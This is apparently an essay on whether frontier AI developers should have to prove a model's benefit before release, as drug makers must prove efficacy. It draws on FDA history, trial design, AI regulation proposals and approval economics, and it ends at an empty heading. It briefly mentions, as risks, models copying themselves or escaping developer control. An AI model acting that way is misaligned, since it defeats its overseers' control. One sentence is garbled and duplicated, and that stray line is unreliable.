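# Should Frontier AI Have to Prove Its Benefit Before Release, as Drugs Must Prove Efficacy?

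## What the drug efficacy rule requires

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, that the drug is safe and that it works. The demand for safety dates from 1938. The demand for proof that a drug works, or proof of efficacy, dates from 1962. (American law says "effectiveness", which for most purposes means the same thing.)

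Should developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar rule? Most AI laws and proposals deal with whether a model is dangerous. A benefit requirement would also make a developer show that its product does good before releasing it or selling it for a particular use. Drugs are the obvious precedent, and how the drug rule works and its rather odd history both bear on whether to copy it.

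### The 1938 Act and thalidomide

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, companies did not have to test a drug before selling it. In 1937, S.E. Massengill dissolved the anti-infective drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and sold it as a liquid medicine. FDA historian John Swann writes in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the company had tested the medicine's taste and color. A basic scientific literature search would have revealed the danger. The medicine killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*, and Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938.

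From then on, a company had to file evidence that a drug was safe before marketing it. But if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect and the company could start selling. The Act did not explicitly require efficacy either, although Swann notes that the agency sometimes reasoned that a particular drug could not be safe unless it worked.

The push for more began with drug prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry and heard about enormous markups. Then a former company executive said that the industry's advertising was bad and, worse, that some of its products didn't work. Swann gives the example of a nitroglycerin advertisement that cited a glowing journal article about a different dosage form from the one on sale. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The industry, the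 American Medical Association and many medical researchers fought it, and the White House did not get involved.

Thalidomide, a sedative from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal, changed that. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States, and the file went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and it lacked data on long-term toxicity, so within the 60 days she sent the application back as incomplete. Merrell appealed to her superiors, who backed her.

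Early in 1961 Kelsey learned from a British medical journal that people taking thalidomide were developing nerve damage. During World War II she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, so she asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She was still waiting late that year when a pediatrician in Germany and a gynecologist in Australia independently traced clusters of severe limb defects to thalidomide.

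Swann puts thalidomide's worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, plus stillbirths that nobody could count. The United States had about 17 cases. Merrell never had permission to sell the drug, but it had given it out for "investigation" to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. About ten of the American cases came from this supply, and the other seven or so came from thalidomide the parents had brought in from abroad. In July 1962 Kefauver's staff leaked the story of Kelsey's review to *The Washington Post*, and on October 10 President Kennedy signed a rewritten version of the bill, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

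Most of the provisions on price competition had fallen out along the way, as *Orphans in the Market* records. The main changes that survived appear in the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*:

- A manufacturer must prove that a drug is effective before selling it, using adequate and well-controlled clinical studies by qualified experts.
- The FDA must actually approve a drug before it goes on sale. The agency got 180 days to decide, and its silence no longer counted as a yes.
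- People who take part in drug trials must give informed consent. The FDA also gained closer control over how companies test drugs on humans.
- The FDA took over the policing of prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission, and advertisements had to be accurate about side effects.
- The agency could set manufacturing standards, and it had to go back over the drugs it had cleared for safety alone since 1938.

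### A safety scandal and an efficacy law

Thalidomide was a good sedative and relieved nausea, but it was unsafe. The FDA had had the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market since 1938, yet the law that resulted from the thalidomide scandal is also called the Drug Efficacy Amendments.

*Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) argues that Kefauver used the thalidomide scandal to pass a bill that had almost nothing to do with it, and that the bill, by reducing the supply of good new drugs, then caused far more deaths than thalidomide did. Charles Hooper runs a consultancy and has advised drug companies on which projects to drop; David Henderson is an economist at the Hoover Institution. They also doubt that the new rule would have stopped thalidomide, citing the drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who wrote that laboratories did not commonly use the strain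 of rodent that would have revealed the damage, and that a drug application of ordinary size might have included too few newborns to show it. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) similarly says that thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals.

On the efficacy clause itself the critics seem to me-too obviously right to need much argument.

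The critics are right about the efficacy clause itself, because proof that thalidomide helped people sleep would not have protected any children.

The FDA had drafted other provisions of Kefauver's final bill specifically to prevent another thalidomide disaster. Before 1962 a company could send an experimental drug to any qualified investigator as long as the label said it was experimental. About ten of the 17 American cases came from thalidomide distributed this way, and the new controls on human trials were aimed at the practice. Kelsey had not foreseen limb defects, but she had asked about pregnancy months before the news broke, which counts against Hooper and Henderson's claim that the agency's reviewers had no reason to suspect the drug's dangers.

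The timing weakens the charge that Kefauver was opportunistic. His hearings had turned up useless and overpriced drugs from 1959 on, and he introduced his bill in 1961, before the thalidomide scandal reached the American public. The scandal got him the votes, but it doesn't show whether his case for the bill was good.

Thalidomide helps show the difference between proof of safety and proof of benefit. It would have passed a test of efficacy and failed a good enough test of safety, while a sugar pill would pass for safety and fail for efficacy. In practice, the FDA never judges safety alone. All drugs have side effects, so the agency calls a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on the label, according to its draft guide for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The greater the risks, the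 larger and more certain the benefit has to be. Proof of benefit can therefore help a dangerous drug win approval. The FDA can approve a cancer drug that makes patients very ill because the drug keeps them alive, but it could not approve a sleeping pill with the same side effects.

### What counts as proof

The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Congress defined this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations that would let qualified experts "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have the effect its maker claims when used as labeled. The company therefore chooses the claim that its trials must support. Beating a placebo can be enough, so a new drug need not be better than those already on sale. But the effect must matter to patients. The FDA may reject a tiny effect as clinically meaningless even if a very large trial detected it with great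 statistical confidence.

An adequate and well-controlled study has to separate the drug's effect from everything else that might make patients look better, such as the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect or a hopeful observer. Studies usually do this with a comparison group, random assignment, and blinding, so that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. The company also has to specify its main analysis in advance. Poor execution can undermine a good design. For instance, if side effects reveal who is on the drug, that knowledge alone may change the result of a test that measures how far patients walk in six minutes.

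A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures. The FDA prefers endpoints that reflect how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint stands in for one of these, as a blood count might for survival, and often produces results sooner. The company has to justify the link between the surrogate and the outcome it replaces. For some drugs, the FDA accepts a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit, under a route called accelerated approval.

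### How many trials

For a long time the FDA's default was to require two pivotal trials, the large late-stage trials on which it bases approval. Since 1997 the law has also allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence from elsewhere. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, who then ran the FDA's center for biologics, and Martin Makary, then the agency's commissioner, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the norm.

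Requiring two trials reduces the risk of approving an ineffective drug by chance. At the usual statistical threshold, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work in one trial and about a 0.06 percent chance of appearing to work in two (0.025 × 0.025). Prasad and Makary accept the arithmetic but say that it fits a world in which companies test inert substances more or less blindly. Companies now usually know a good deal about how a drug acts before they test it on patients. A pivotal trial costs perhaps $30 million to $150 million, and repeating a badly designed one can produce the same misleading result.

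A second trial is more useful when fewer of the drugs being tested work. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, that 100 of them work, and that a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. One trial each would pass 90 working drugs and about 22 ineffective ones, so roughly a fifth of the drugs that pass would not work. A second trial would remove nearly all of the ineffective drugs, but also nine that work. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked instead, one trial each would pass 450 working drugs and 12 or 13 ineffective ones, so under 3 percent of those that pass would not work. Similarly, according to the FDA's draft guide, a single trial at the usual threshold may not be enough when the disease and the drug are poorly understood.

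Under that draft, released in June 2026, a company with one trial should generally have either a highly persuasive result or strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in its client note *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), interprets the draft as making one trial the formal default while largely writing down what the agency already did. Past approvals support that interpretation. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had a single pivotal trial, and Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 on, approvals were most often based on one study. According to AJMC, a managed-care journal, the change matters most for common diseases because drugs for cancer and rare diseases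 often had only one trial already.

The policy is not entirely settled. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials were unhappy with how the agency had developed and announced it. Makary and Prasad had both left their posts by late July. The June document is a nonbinding draft, open for comment until September 22. The statute has not changed, and the FDA can still ask for a second trial, for example when a drug's mechanism is vague or when the first trial left out many of the people who would take it.

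### Indications, labels and off-label use

The FDA approves a drug for an indication, which is a specific use in a specific group of patients. The label states the indication, doses and warnings. The balance of benefit and risk for the same drug can be completely different from one indication to another. Thalidomide, the drug that Kelsey held up, is back on the market with guidance that pregnant women should not take it, and doctors use it for skin conditions arising from leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a cancer.

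The efficacy rule restricts sellers much more than doctors, who may prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for purposes other than the approved one. Hooper and Henderson cite an estimate that more than one in five outpatient prescriptions are off-label. When Eli Lilly introduced Prozac for depression, some doctors tried it for premenstrual syndrome and found that it helped many women. Lilly could not advertise that use, or even recommend it to doctors in private, until it had tested the drug for that purpose and won approval.

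Hooper and Henderson conclude that the FDA's certificate of efficacy adds little, since patients happily take drugs without one. I doubt that this follows.

Drugs prescribed off-label have already passed a safety review and been shown to work for at least one use, so their popularity is weak evidence of how drugs with no proof at all would fare.

### One drug from first test to approval

A hypothetical company is developing corvadine, a drug to prevent migraine. After laboratory and animal work, the company applies to test it on people, and the FDA can put the trial on hold if it sees a danger. An ethics board reviews the plan, and every volunteer gives informed consent. In phase 1, 40 healthy volunteers take rising doses so the company can learn how the body handles the drug and how much people tolerate. In phase 2, 300 patients take one of three doses or a placebo, and the company looks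 for signs of an effect and picks a dose. It then meets with the FDA to discuss the design of the pivotal trial.

That trial, phase 3, enrolls 1,200 adults who have about eight migraine days a month. A computer assigns half to corvadine and half to an identical placebo. The primary endpoint, fixed in advance, is the change in monthly migraine days after 12 weeks. Migraine days fall from 8 to 4.2 in the corvadine group. They also fall in the placebo group, from 8 to 6, partly because people tend to join a trial when their attacks are at their worst. Only the difference between the groups, 1.8 days, counts as the drug's effect, which is less than half of the 3.8-day improvement its users noticed.

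Corvadine acts on the same target as several approved migraine drugs, so the FDA accepts their trials as confirmatory evidence and does not ask for a second pivotal trial. It does ask for more safety data, because people will take the drug for years. In a longer study, one patient in a hundred develops abnormal liver tests. The reviewers weigh that against 1.8 fewer days of migraine a month and approve the drug to prevent migraine in adults, with a warning.

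The company may now advertise corvadine for that use only. A neurologist can immediately prescribe it for cluster headaches, but the company needs new evidence before it can promote the drug for them. Most drugs that enter human testing are never approved. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi write in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that a successful drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from idea to pharmacy.

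Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer would first have to claim that its model achieves a particular result for a named group of users in a named use, such as fewer missed diagnoses by emergency doctors. The result would have to matter to those users. The developer would then have to run a controlled trial comparing people who work with the model and people who work without it. A regulator could forbid the sale of the model for that use unless the gain was real, large enough to matter and worth the risks. Tests showing that the model will not help anyone build a weapon would not be enough, because a model can pass all of them and still benefit no one.

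## Who wants AI to prove its benefit, and what the law asks now

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering whether to hold back advanced AI models until they were "proven safe," "just like an FDA drug." The quotation appears in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an essay attacking the idea. The FDA also requires proof that a drug works, which Hassett's comparison leaves out.

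Most proposals for an "FDA for AI" leave out the same half.

### Proposals that stop at safety

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and on how the FDA regulates the riskiest class of medical devices. Under its proposal, the developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other companies build products) would need a regulator's approval before making it widely available. The application would include outside audits, the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and possibly a small supervised trial in real conditions. In high-risk fields, a company that built a product on the model would need separate approval for the product.

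The paper correctly describes the FDA as requiring proof of both efficacy and safety, but in its discussion of AI, developers have to prove only safety. Even the studies it suggests for finished products, which would resemble clinical studies, are meant "to approximate risks." One example is a study of software that allocates doctors' time according to patients' symptoms. The same study could measure whether patients got better care, but that isn't its stated purpose. The paper does say that regulation "needs to strike a risk-benefit balance," but it says so in a passage about giving outsiders access to models and proposes no test of benefit there.

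*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme of approval regulation, in which a firm must run tests and a regulator uses the results to allow or refuse the next step. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating the conditions for its use. The experiments are meant to demonstrate safety, though a footnote mentions that the FDA also requires efficacy.

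That omission makes more sense given the scheme's main model, the Federal Aviation Administration's system for certifying aircraft. The agency checks that a new plane is safe, but the manufacturer doesn't have to show that anyone needs it. Airlines decide whether it is worth buying. Congress set a stricter rule for drugs in 1962, after hearing that companies were selling medicines that didn't work. Proof of safety may be enough for AI if its buyers can judge quality as well as airlines can, but that is less likely if they, like patients, struggle to tell whether a product works.

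### The case for proving benefit

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that calls for licensing AI deal with risks and take the benefits for granted. It reprints several of these calls, including Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted an agency to license the most capable models and test them for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves.

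The institute argues that AI will always have the potential to do harm, so regulators must judge whether its benefits outweigh its harms, and they need evidence of specific benefits to do that. It said in 2024 that this evidence was lacking and that people were relying on "breezy assertions that AI is inherently innovative." It proposes that regulators examine safety and efficacy together, and that developers be required to explain how a system works, what problem it addresses and what good it does. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also called for balancing the risks of AI against its benefits in 2023.

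The AI Now Institute says that measures of benefit should include benefits to society generally, rather than rest mainly on profit or growth. It admits that such benefits are hard to measure, as people trying to verify cuts in carbon emissions have found. One reason to look beyond revenue is that an AI system often affects people other than its buyer. A drug trial measures the health of the patients who take the drug. But an employer who buys software to screen job applicants may save money while the software rejects good applicants, and a trial that measured only the employer's savings would count the software as a success.

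The institute also expects such a rule to produce the missing evidence. It cites Amy Kapczynski, a member of the project's advisory council, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. A rich technology firm that faces only fines has less reason to find out, because it can treat them as a routine expense.

This is a stronger argument for running trials than for requiring them before release. A government could pay universities to test AI in schools and hospitals while people kept using it. The AI Now Institute replies that a regulator has the most leverage before a product goes on sale, and that even the FDA has a much worse record of acting against products already on the market. This reply has some force, particularly where only the company holds the data. But public studies would not delay release, and the institute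 does not show that they would fail.

The claim that evidence is lacking also dates from August 2024, so it needs checking against the trials that researchers have published since.

The institute is cautious about frontier models themselves. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and it says that the FDA's approach works best for finished products with a known use. Companies that make general-purpose systems are less likely to make specific, testable claims, and no one can list in advance all the harms such a system might do. At a minimum, the institute calls for clear documentation of the underlying models, including their training data. Its argument therefore supports a benefit requirement for, say, a tutoring program built on a frontier model, but gives much less support to holding back the model itself until the developer has proved its benefit.

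Even a finished product that performs well in controlled tests may fail in ordinary use. The institute adds that efficacy tests could threaten the existence of some kinds of AI, because researchers don't yet have methods to confirm the claimed benefits. This doesn't clearly favor the rule. A product with no good test may be worthless or useful in a way that is hard to measure, and a regulator that waited for proof would block it either way.

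### The case against an FDA for AI

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* follows up a 2023 article by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson against licensing AI. It mainly argues that delay kills people without anyone noticing. Its leading example is beta blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after they reached Europeans. Officials get blamed when a drug they approved injures people, but rarely when patients die because a useful drug is still under review, so they have a reason to be too cautious. The AIDS patients and activists who protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 were unusual because they knew what they were waiting for.

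The essay predicts that delay would do even more damage in AI. A drug is designed and tested for a specific use, while a frontier model has countless uses, most of them harmless. People can use the same model to read medical scans, translate records, detect fraud and find security flaws in software. A regulator that held up the model would hold up all of these uses at once and could slow progress across the economy. The essay also objects that compulsory approval of a tool for producing speech may violate the First Amendment.

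The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often lasts before it is replaced. The drug figure includes years of laboratory work before any human trial, so the two figures measure different things. A trial of an AI tutor or a coding assistant might take a few months. That is still a large part of the time before the model is replaced, and a developer that had to run a new trial for every version might never catch up.

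Large firms would gain from the rule, the essay continues, because they can afford legal fees and delays that a startup or a university laboratory could not. Supporters of FDA-style rules concede much of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could limit the number of developers, and the AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition. The objection is weaker for frontier models than for the products built on them. The most capable models of 2024 cost more than $100 million each to train, according to *Certified Safe*, so few small firms were making them. Many small firms build products on other companies' models, and the AI Now Institute thinks proof of efficacy makes the most sense for those products. Its preferred version of the rule is therefore also the one most likely to hurt startups.

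Hassett was talking about proof of safety, and the essay attacks that idea. Its complaint about delay applies more strongly to a benefit requirement, because a developer can look for many dangerous abilities in a laboratory but usually has to watch people use a model to find out whether it helps them.

The essay accepts some oversight, including voluntary testing, common standards, fast responses to concrete threats and early access to new models for people who defend computer networks. It also insists that any safety evaluation consider the benefits that a delay would postpone, such as faster diagnoses and new drugs. The AI Now Institute wants benefits to count too, but it would put the burden on developers to produce evidence of them. The essay assumes that the benefits are large and objects to making anyone wait for them.

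### What the United States requires

The administration soon backed away from Hassett's remark. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded by praising President Trump's support for innovation. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order sets up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." The developer of such a model may volunteer to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," whom the government helps to choose. The public release may come later still.

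The order does not require developers to show that their models do any good. Which models it covers depends on their cyber capabilities, not their benefits. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Hassett's own deputy, Ryan Baasch, was among those who pushed for that language. The same report credits David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, with keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

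The administration finalized the detailed framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). So outsiders can't tell whether officials count a model's benefits in its favor.

The ban on licensing also covers only one section of the order, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as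 licensing in practice. Export controls serve national security and foreign policy, and they don't require an exporter to prove that its product helps anyone.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed an accord on "super intelligence," Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. All four concern safety. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

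### What the European Union requires

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to test them, assess and reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't require them to prove that a model benefits anyone or to get the Commission's approval before releasing it.

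The Act comes a little closer to a test of efficacy in its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, which require a system to be suitably accurate. But an accurate system may bring no benefit, since a hiring tool can correctly predict which applicants an employer will like without improving the employer's choice. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

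### Proposals before lawmakers

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for much stricter American rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government would have something like the FDA's power to say no, but it would use that power on grounds of danger, and developers would not have to prove benefit.

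Benefit does appear in draft legislation from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first version was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of June 2. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come about in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

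Licensed auditors would judge whether a developer had done enough to reduce these risks. In the draft, "enough" means that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The July text of the bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps this definition, and the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, calls it the benchmark for the auditors.

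Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of causing a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $50 million. If the auditor accepts that the model will be worth $5 billion to its users, the benefits are a hundred times the expected loss, even without safeguards. If the chance were one in five, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and the developer would have to cut the risk by more than half. The test could therefore be quite weak for a popular product, unless auditors gave extra weight to disasters or were hard to convince about benefits.

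The definition does not specify what evidence should convince them. The word "anticipated" suggests that a forecast would be enough, whereas the FDA wants results from controlled trials. A model with almost no benefit could also pass if its catastrophic risk was even smaller. Under this bill, a developer could use benefits to justify risks but would not have to prove benefit as a drug company does. The AI Now Institute's complaint about breezy assertions applies most strongly here, because an auditor without trial results would be weighing the company's forecast of benefits against a guess about the risk of a rare disaster.

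## Theory: when a test before release does more good than harm

A regulator that decides which products may go on sale can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets a bad product onto the market, and a false refusal keeps a good one off it. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, also count the delay of a good product as a kind of false refusal. A test before release reduces false approvals, but it refuses some good products and delays the rest. Whether that is a good bargain depends on a handful of quantities:

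- p, the chance that the product is good
- B, its monthly benefit if it is good, and H, its monthly harm if it is bad
- L, the number of months before something better replaces it
- d, the number of months the test takes
- s, the chance that a good product passes, and t, the chance that a bad one fails

Immediate release is worth L[pB − (1 − p)H] on average. Testing first is worth (L − d)[psB − (1 − p)(1 − t)H], minus the cost of the test. The test shortens the product's time on the market and blocks some of the benefit, but it blocks most of the harm.

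Suppose a good product provides 10 units of benefit a month and a bad one does 20 units of harm. The test takes six months, passes 90 percent of good products and stops 80 percent of bad ones.

| Chance the product is good | Market life | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 months | 126 | 92.4 |
| 90% | 180 months | 1,260 | 1,339.8 |
| 60% | 18 months | −36 | 45.6 |

In the first row, the test raises the value of an average month on the market from 7 to 7.7, but it uses up a third of the months. A product that sells for 15 years has time to make up that loss, and the test breaks even at a product life of 66 months. The third product is so doubtful that releasing it untested would do harm on average. For a product with an 18-month life, testing is the best choice when the chance that the product is good is between about 31 and 81 percent. Above that range it is better to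 release the product at once, and below it to refuse the product without testing.

The table leaves out the cost of the test, which can be large. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments, not the official decision that follows. In the second row, a test that cost more than 79.8 would no longer be worth running.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) build a fuller version of this calculation for drugs in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. They add up a drug's yearly value to society from the day of approval to the day of withdrawal, if there is one. They stress that judging a regulator requires looking at the timing of its decisions as well as its two error rates. They also assume that companies would develop more drugs without the FDA, since research would cost less. A strict rule can therefore prevent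 some products from ever being invented, and these don't appear in any count of refusals.

### Withdrawals and successors

The formulas assume that people keep using a bad product for its whole market life. If they instead drop it after six months, immediate release becomes better than testing for the product with a 60 percent chance of being good, by 60 to 55.2. Testing is better again if people take longer than about seven months to drop it. Release also becomes better for the long-lived product in the second row, by 1,608 to 1,407. When users can drop bad products themselves, the test prevents little harm, but it still keeps a tenth of the good products off the market for 15 years.

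The formulas also subtract the six months of testing from the product's time on the market. That is right if a rival's untested model arrives on schedule and replaces it. But if a rule delayed every model equally, the successor would also be six months late, and each model would keep its full 18 months on the market. Users would keep using the previous model during testing, so they would get each new model six months later than they might have.

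The size of that loss depends on how much better the new model is than the previous one. If the previous model has passed its own test and is worth 6 a month, six months of it add 36 to the first row, and testing produces more value than immediate release, 128.4 compared with 126. If the new model is twice as good as the old one, immediate release produces more, 126 compared with 115.5. Delay therefore does the most harm when progress is fastest. The calculation also assumes that the rule applies to every developer, including foreign ones.

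Waiting may also cause harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of AI systems that anyone can download. The model includes a yearly penalty for delay and a separate term for the harm that builds up before release.

### Buyers who cannot judge quality

A test may also change how many people use a product. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad will pay only for average quality, so a company that spends more to make a good product may not get its money back. Some buyers won't buy at all.

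*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models how approval could help. A firm knows slightly more than the regulator about its product, but neither knows the product's true quality. The firm can run experiments whose results everyone sees, and then apply for approval or give up. Because the regulator has a higher standard than the firm and can veto the product, the firm experiments more than it otherwise would, and there is less uncertainty about the products that reach the market.

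In the second half of the model, many consumers try products one at a time, learn from experience and switch if they think they can do better. When products are regulated, consumers are more willing to try them and switch more readily to better ones, even if regulation does little or nothing to raise average quality and even if consumers don't mind risk. Regulation can therefore increase sales even though it is a barrier to entry.

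Carpenter and colleagues say that this is not a complete case for creating an FDA, because they have not modeled all the costs of one. The effect also depends on users learning the trial results, through a label for example. It would have to be fairly large too. In the first row of the table, approval would have to raise use by 36 percent for testing to do as well as immediate release. Consumers took up chatbots in enormous numbers without any certificate, so distrust can't have been much of an obstacle for them. It may be more of one for hospitals and schools, which are accountable for what they buy.

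### Companies that choose how much to test

The formula uses fixed values for the chance that a product is good and for the test's error rates. But companies consider the regulator's standard when deciding what to test and when to stop.

Carpenter and Ting, whose model forms the first half of the one above, study how this affects the regulator's mistakes. Firms with weak products sometimes quit after a failed experiment, so the regulator never sees a random sample of products. It can deter firms from submitting the worst products, but it can't reliably distinguish those just below its standard from those just above. Raising the standard reduces false approvals but increases false refusals.

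The model also predicts that more of the false approvals go to large firms when firms apply after little testing, and to small firms when they apply after long testing. After little testing, the regulator is more suspicious of a small firm, because further tests would be expensive for it and it may be trying to avoid them. After long testing, a small firm that has kept paying for experiments seems to believe in its product, and the regulator sometimes trusts it too much. Carpenter and Ting found support for the prediction in the FDA's approvals of new drugs. A rule's error rates therefore depend partly on who applies, so a regulator couldn't work them out from the trial's design alone.

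Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, ask who should control the approval decision. In their model, a company pays for research and profits from approval whether its product is good or bad. As results come in, the company and the regulator revise their estimate of the chance that the product is good. The company quits if the estimate falls too low, and the regulator approves once it is high enough. If the regulator requires a higher estimate, the company needs more favorable results to win approval, so it quits sooner. The regulator can therefore sometimes get more evidence by committing in advance to a lower approval threshold.

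They compare three arrangements, each roughly matching a period in American drug law. At first, companies decided when to stop testing, and doctors and patients decided whether to use the drug. After 1938, the FDA could ask for more data if it wasn't satisfied. After 1962, it could also commit to a standard before the research began.

If research were free and instant, company control would clearly be worst. In the example above, buyers gain 10 from a good product and lose 20 from a bad one, so they break even when they are two-thirds sure that a product is good. If they start out 60 percent sure, the company needs to raise their estimate only slightly, and it stops testing as soon as it has. It persuades buyers 90 percent of the time, with every good product and three-quarters of the bad ones, and on average the buyers gain nothing. A regulator that fixed its standard beforehand would learn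 which products were good and make no mistakes.

The ranking largely reverses when research is expensive or delay is costly. Companies then give up on good products too early under all three arrangements. A regulator makes this worse because it sets a high standard and leaves the company to pay for the research. Society can do better by letting the company decide when to stop testing and letting its customers decide whether to buy.

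The model assumes that everyone sees the research. Under that assumption, it seems to support releasing frontier AI without a benefit requirement, since delay does more harm when a product has a short market life. A developer that could run ten trials in private and publish only the best one would break the assumption. A duty to register trials and publish all the results would restore it without giving anyone a veto over release.

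### Officials and blame

Even a well-designed test can go wrong if officials fear blame for harm more than blame for delay, as critics of an FDA for AI warn. Some false approvals become notorious, such as that of the painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and an FDA epidemiologist suggested that choosing it over similar drugs had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths.

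False refusals are much harder to see. Carpenter and Ting left them out of their statistical analysis, partly because it would be almost impossible to know which drugs regulators everywhere had wrongly rejected. Critics of the FDA often cite an estimate that the late arrival of one beta blocker caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible but say it lacks a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication.

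A cautious official who counts every harm three times would prefer testing to immediate release, by 82.8 to 54, for the product in the first row of the table, even though immediate release would be better for the public. The public loses 33.6 if the product is tested first, and no individual can show that the loss fell on them.

But groups that represent patients with a particular disease often push drug regulators to approve faster, while consumer-safety groups push for caution. An AI regulator would constantly hear complaints about delay from developers and from customers who had used the previous model and wanted the next one. The bias toward caution may therefore be weaker in AI than in medicine. A legislature could also limit that bias with deadlines or with error rates fixed in advance, which some researchers have calculated for individual diseases.

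### Learning when harm cannot be undone

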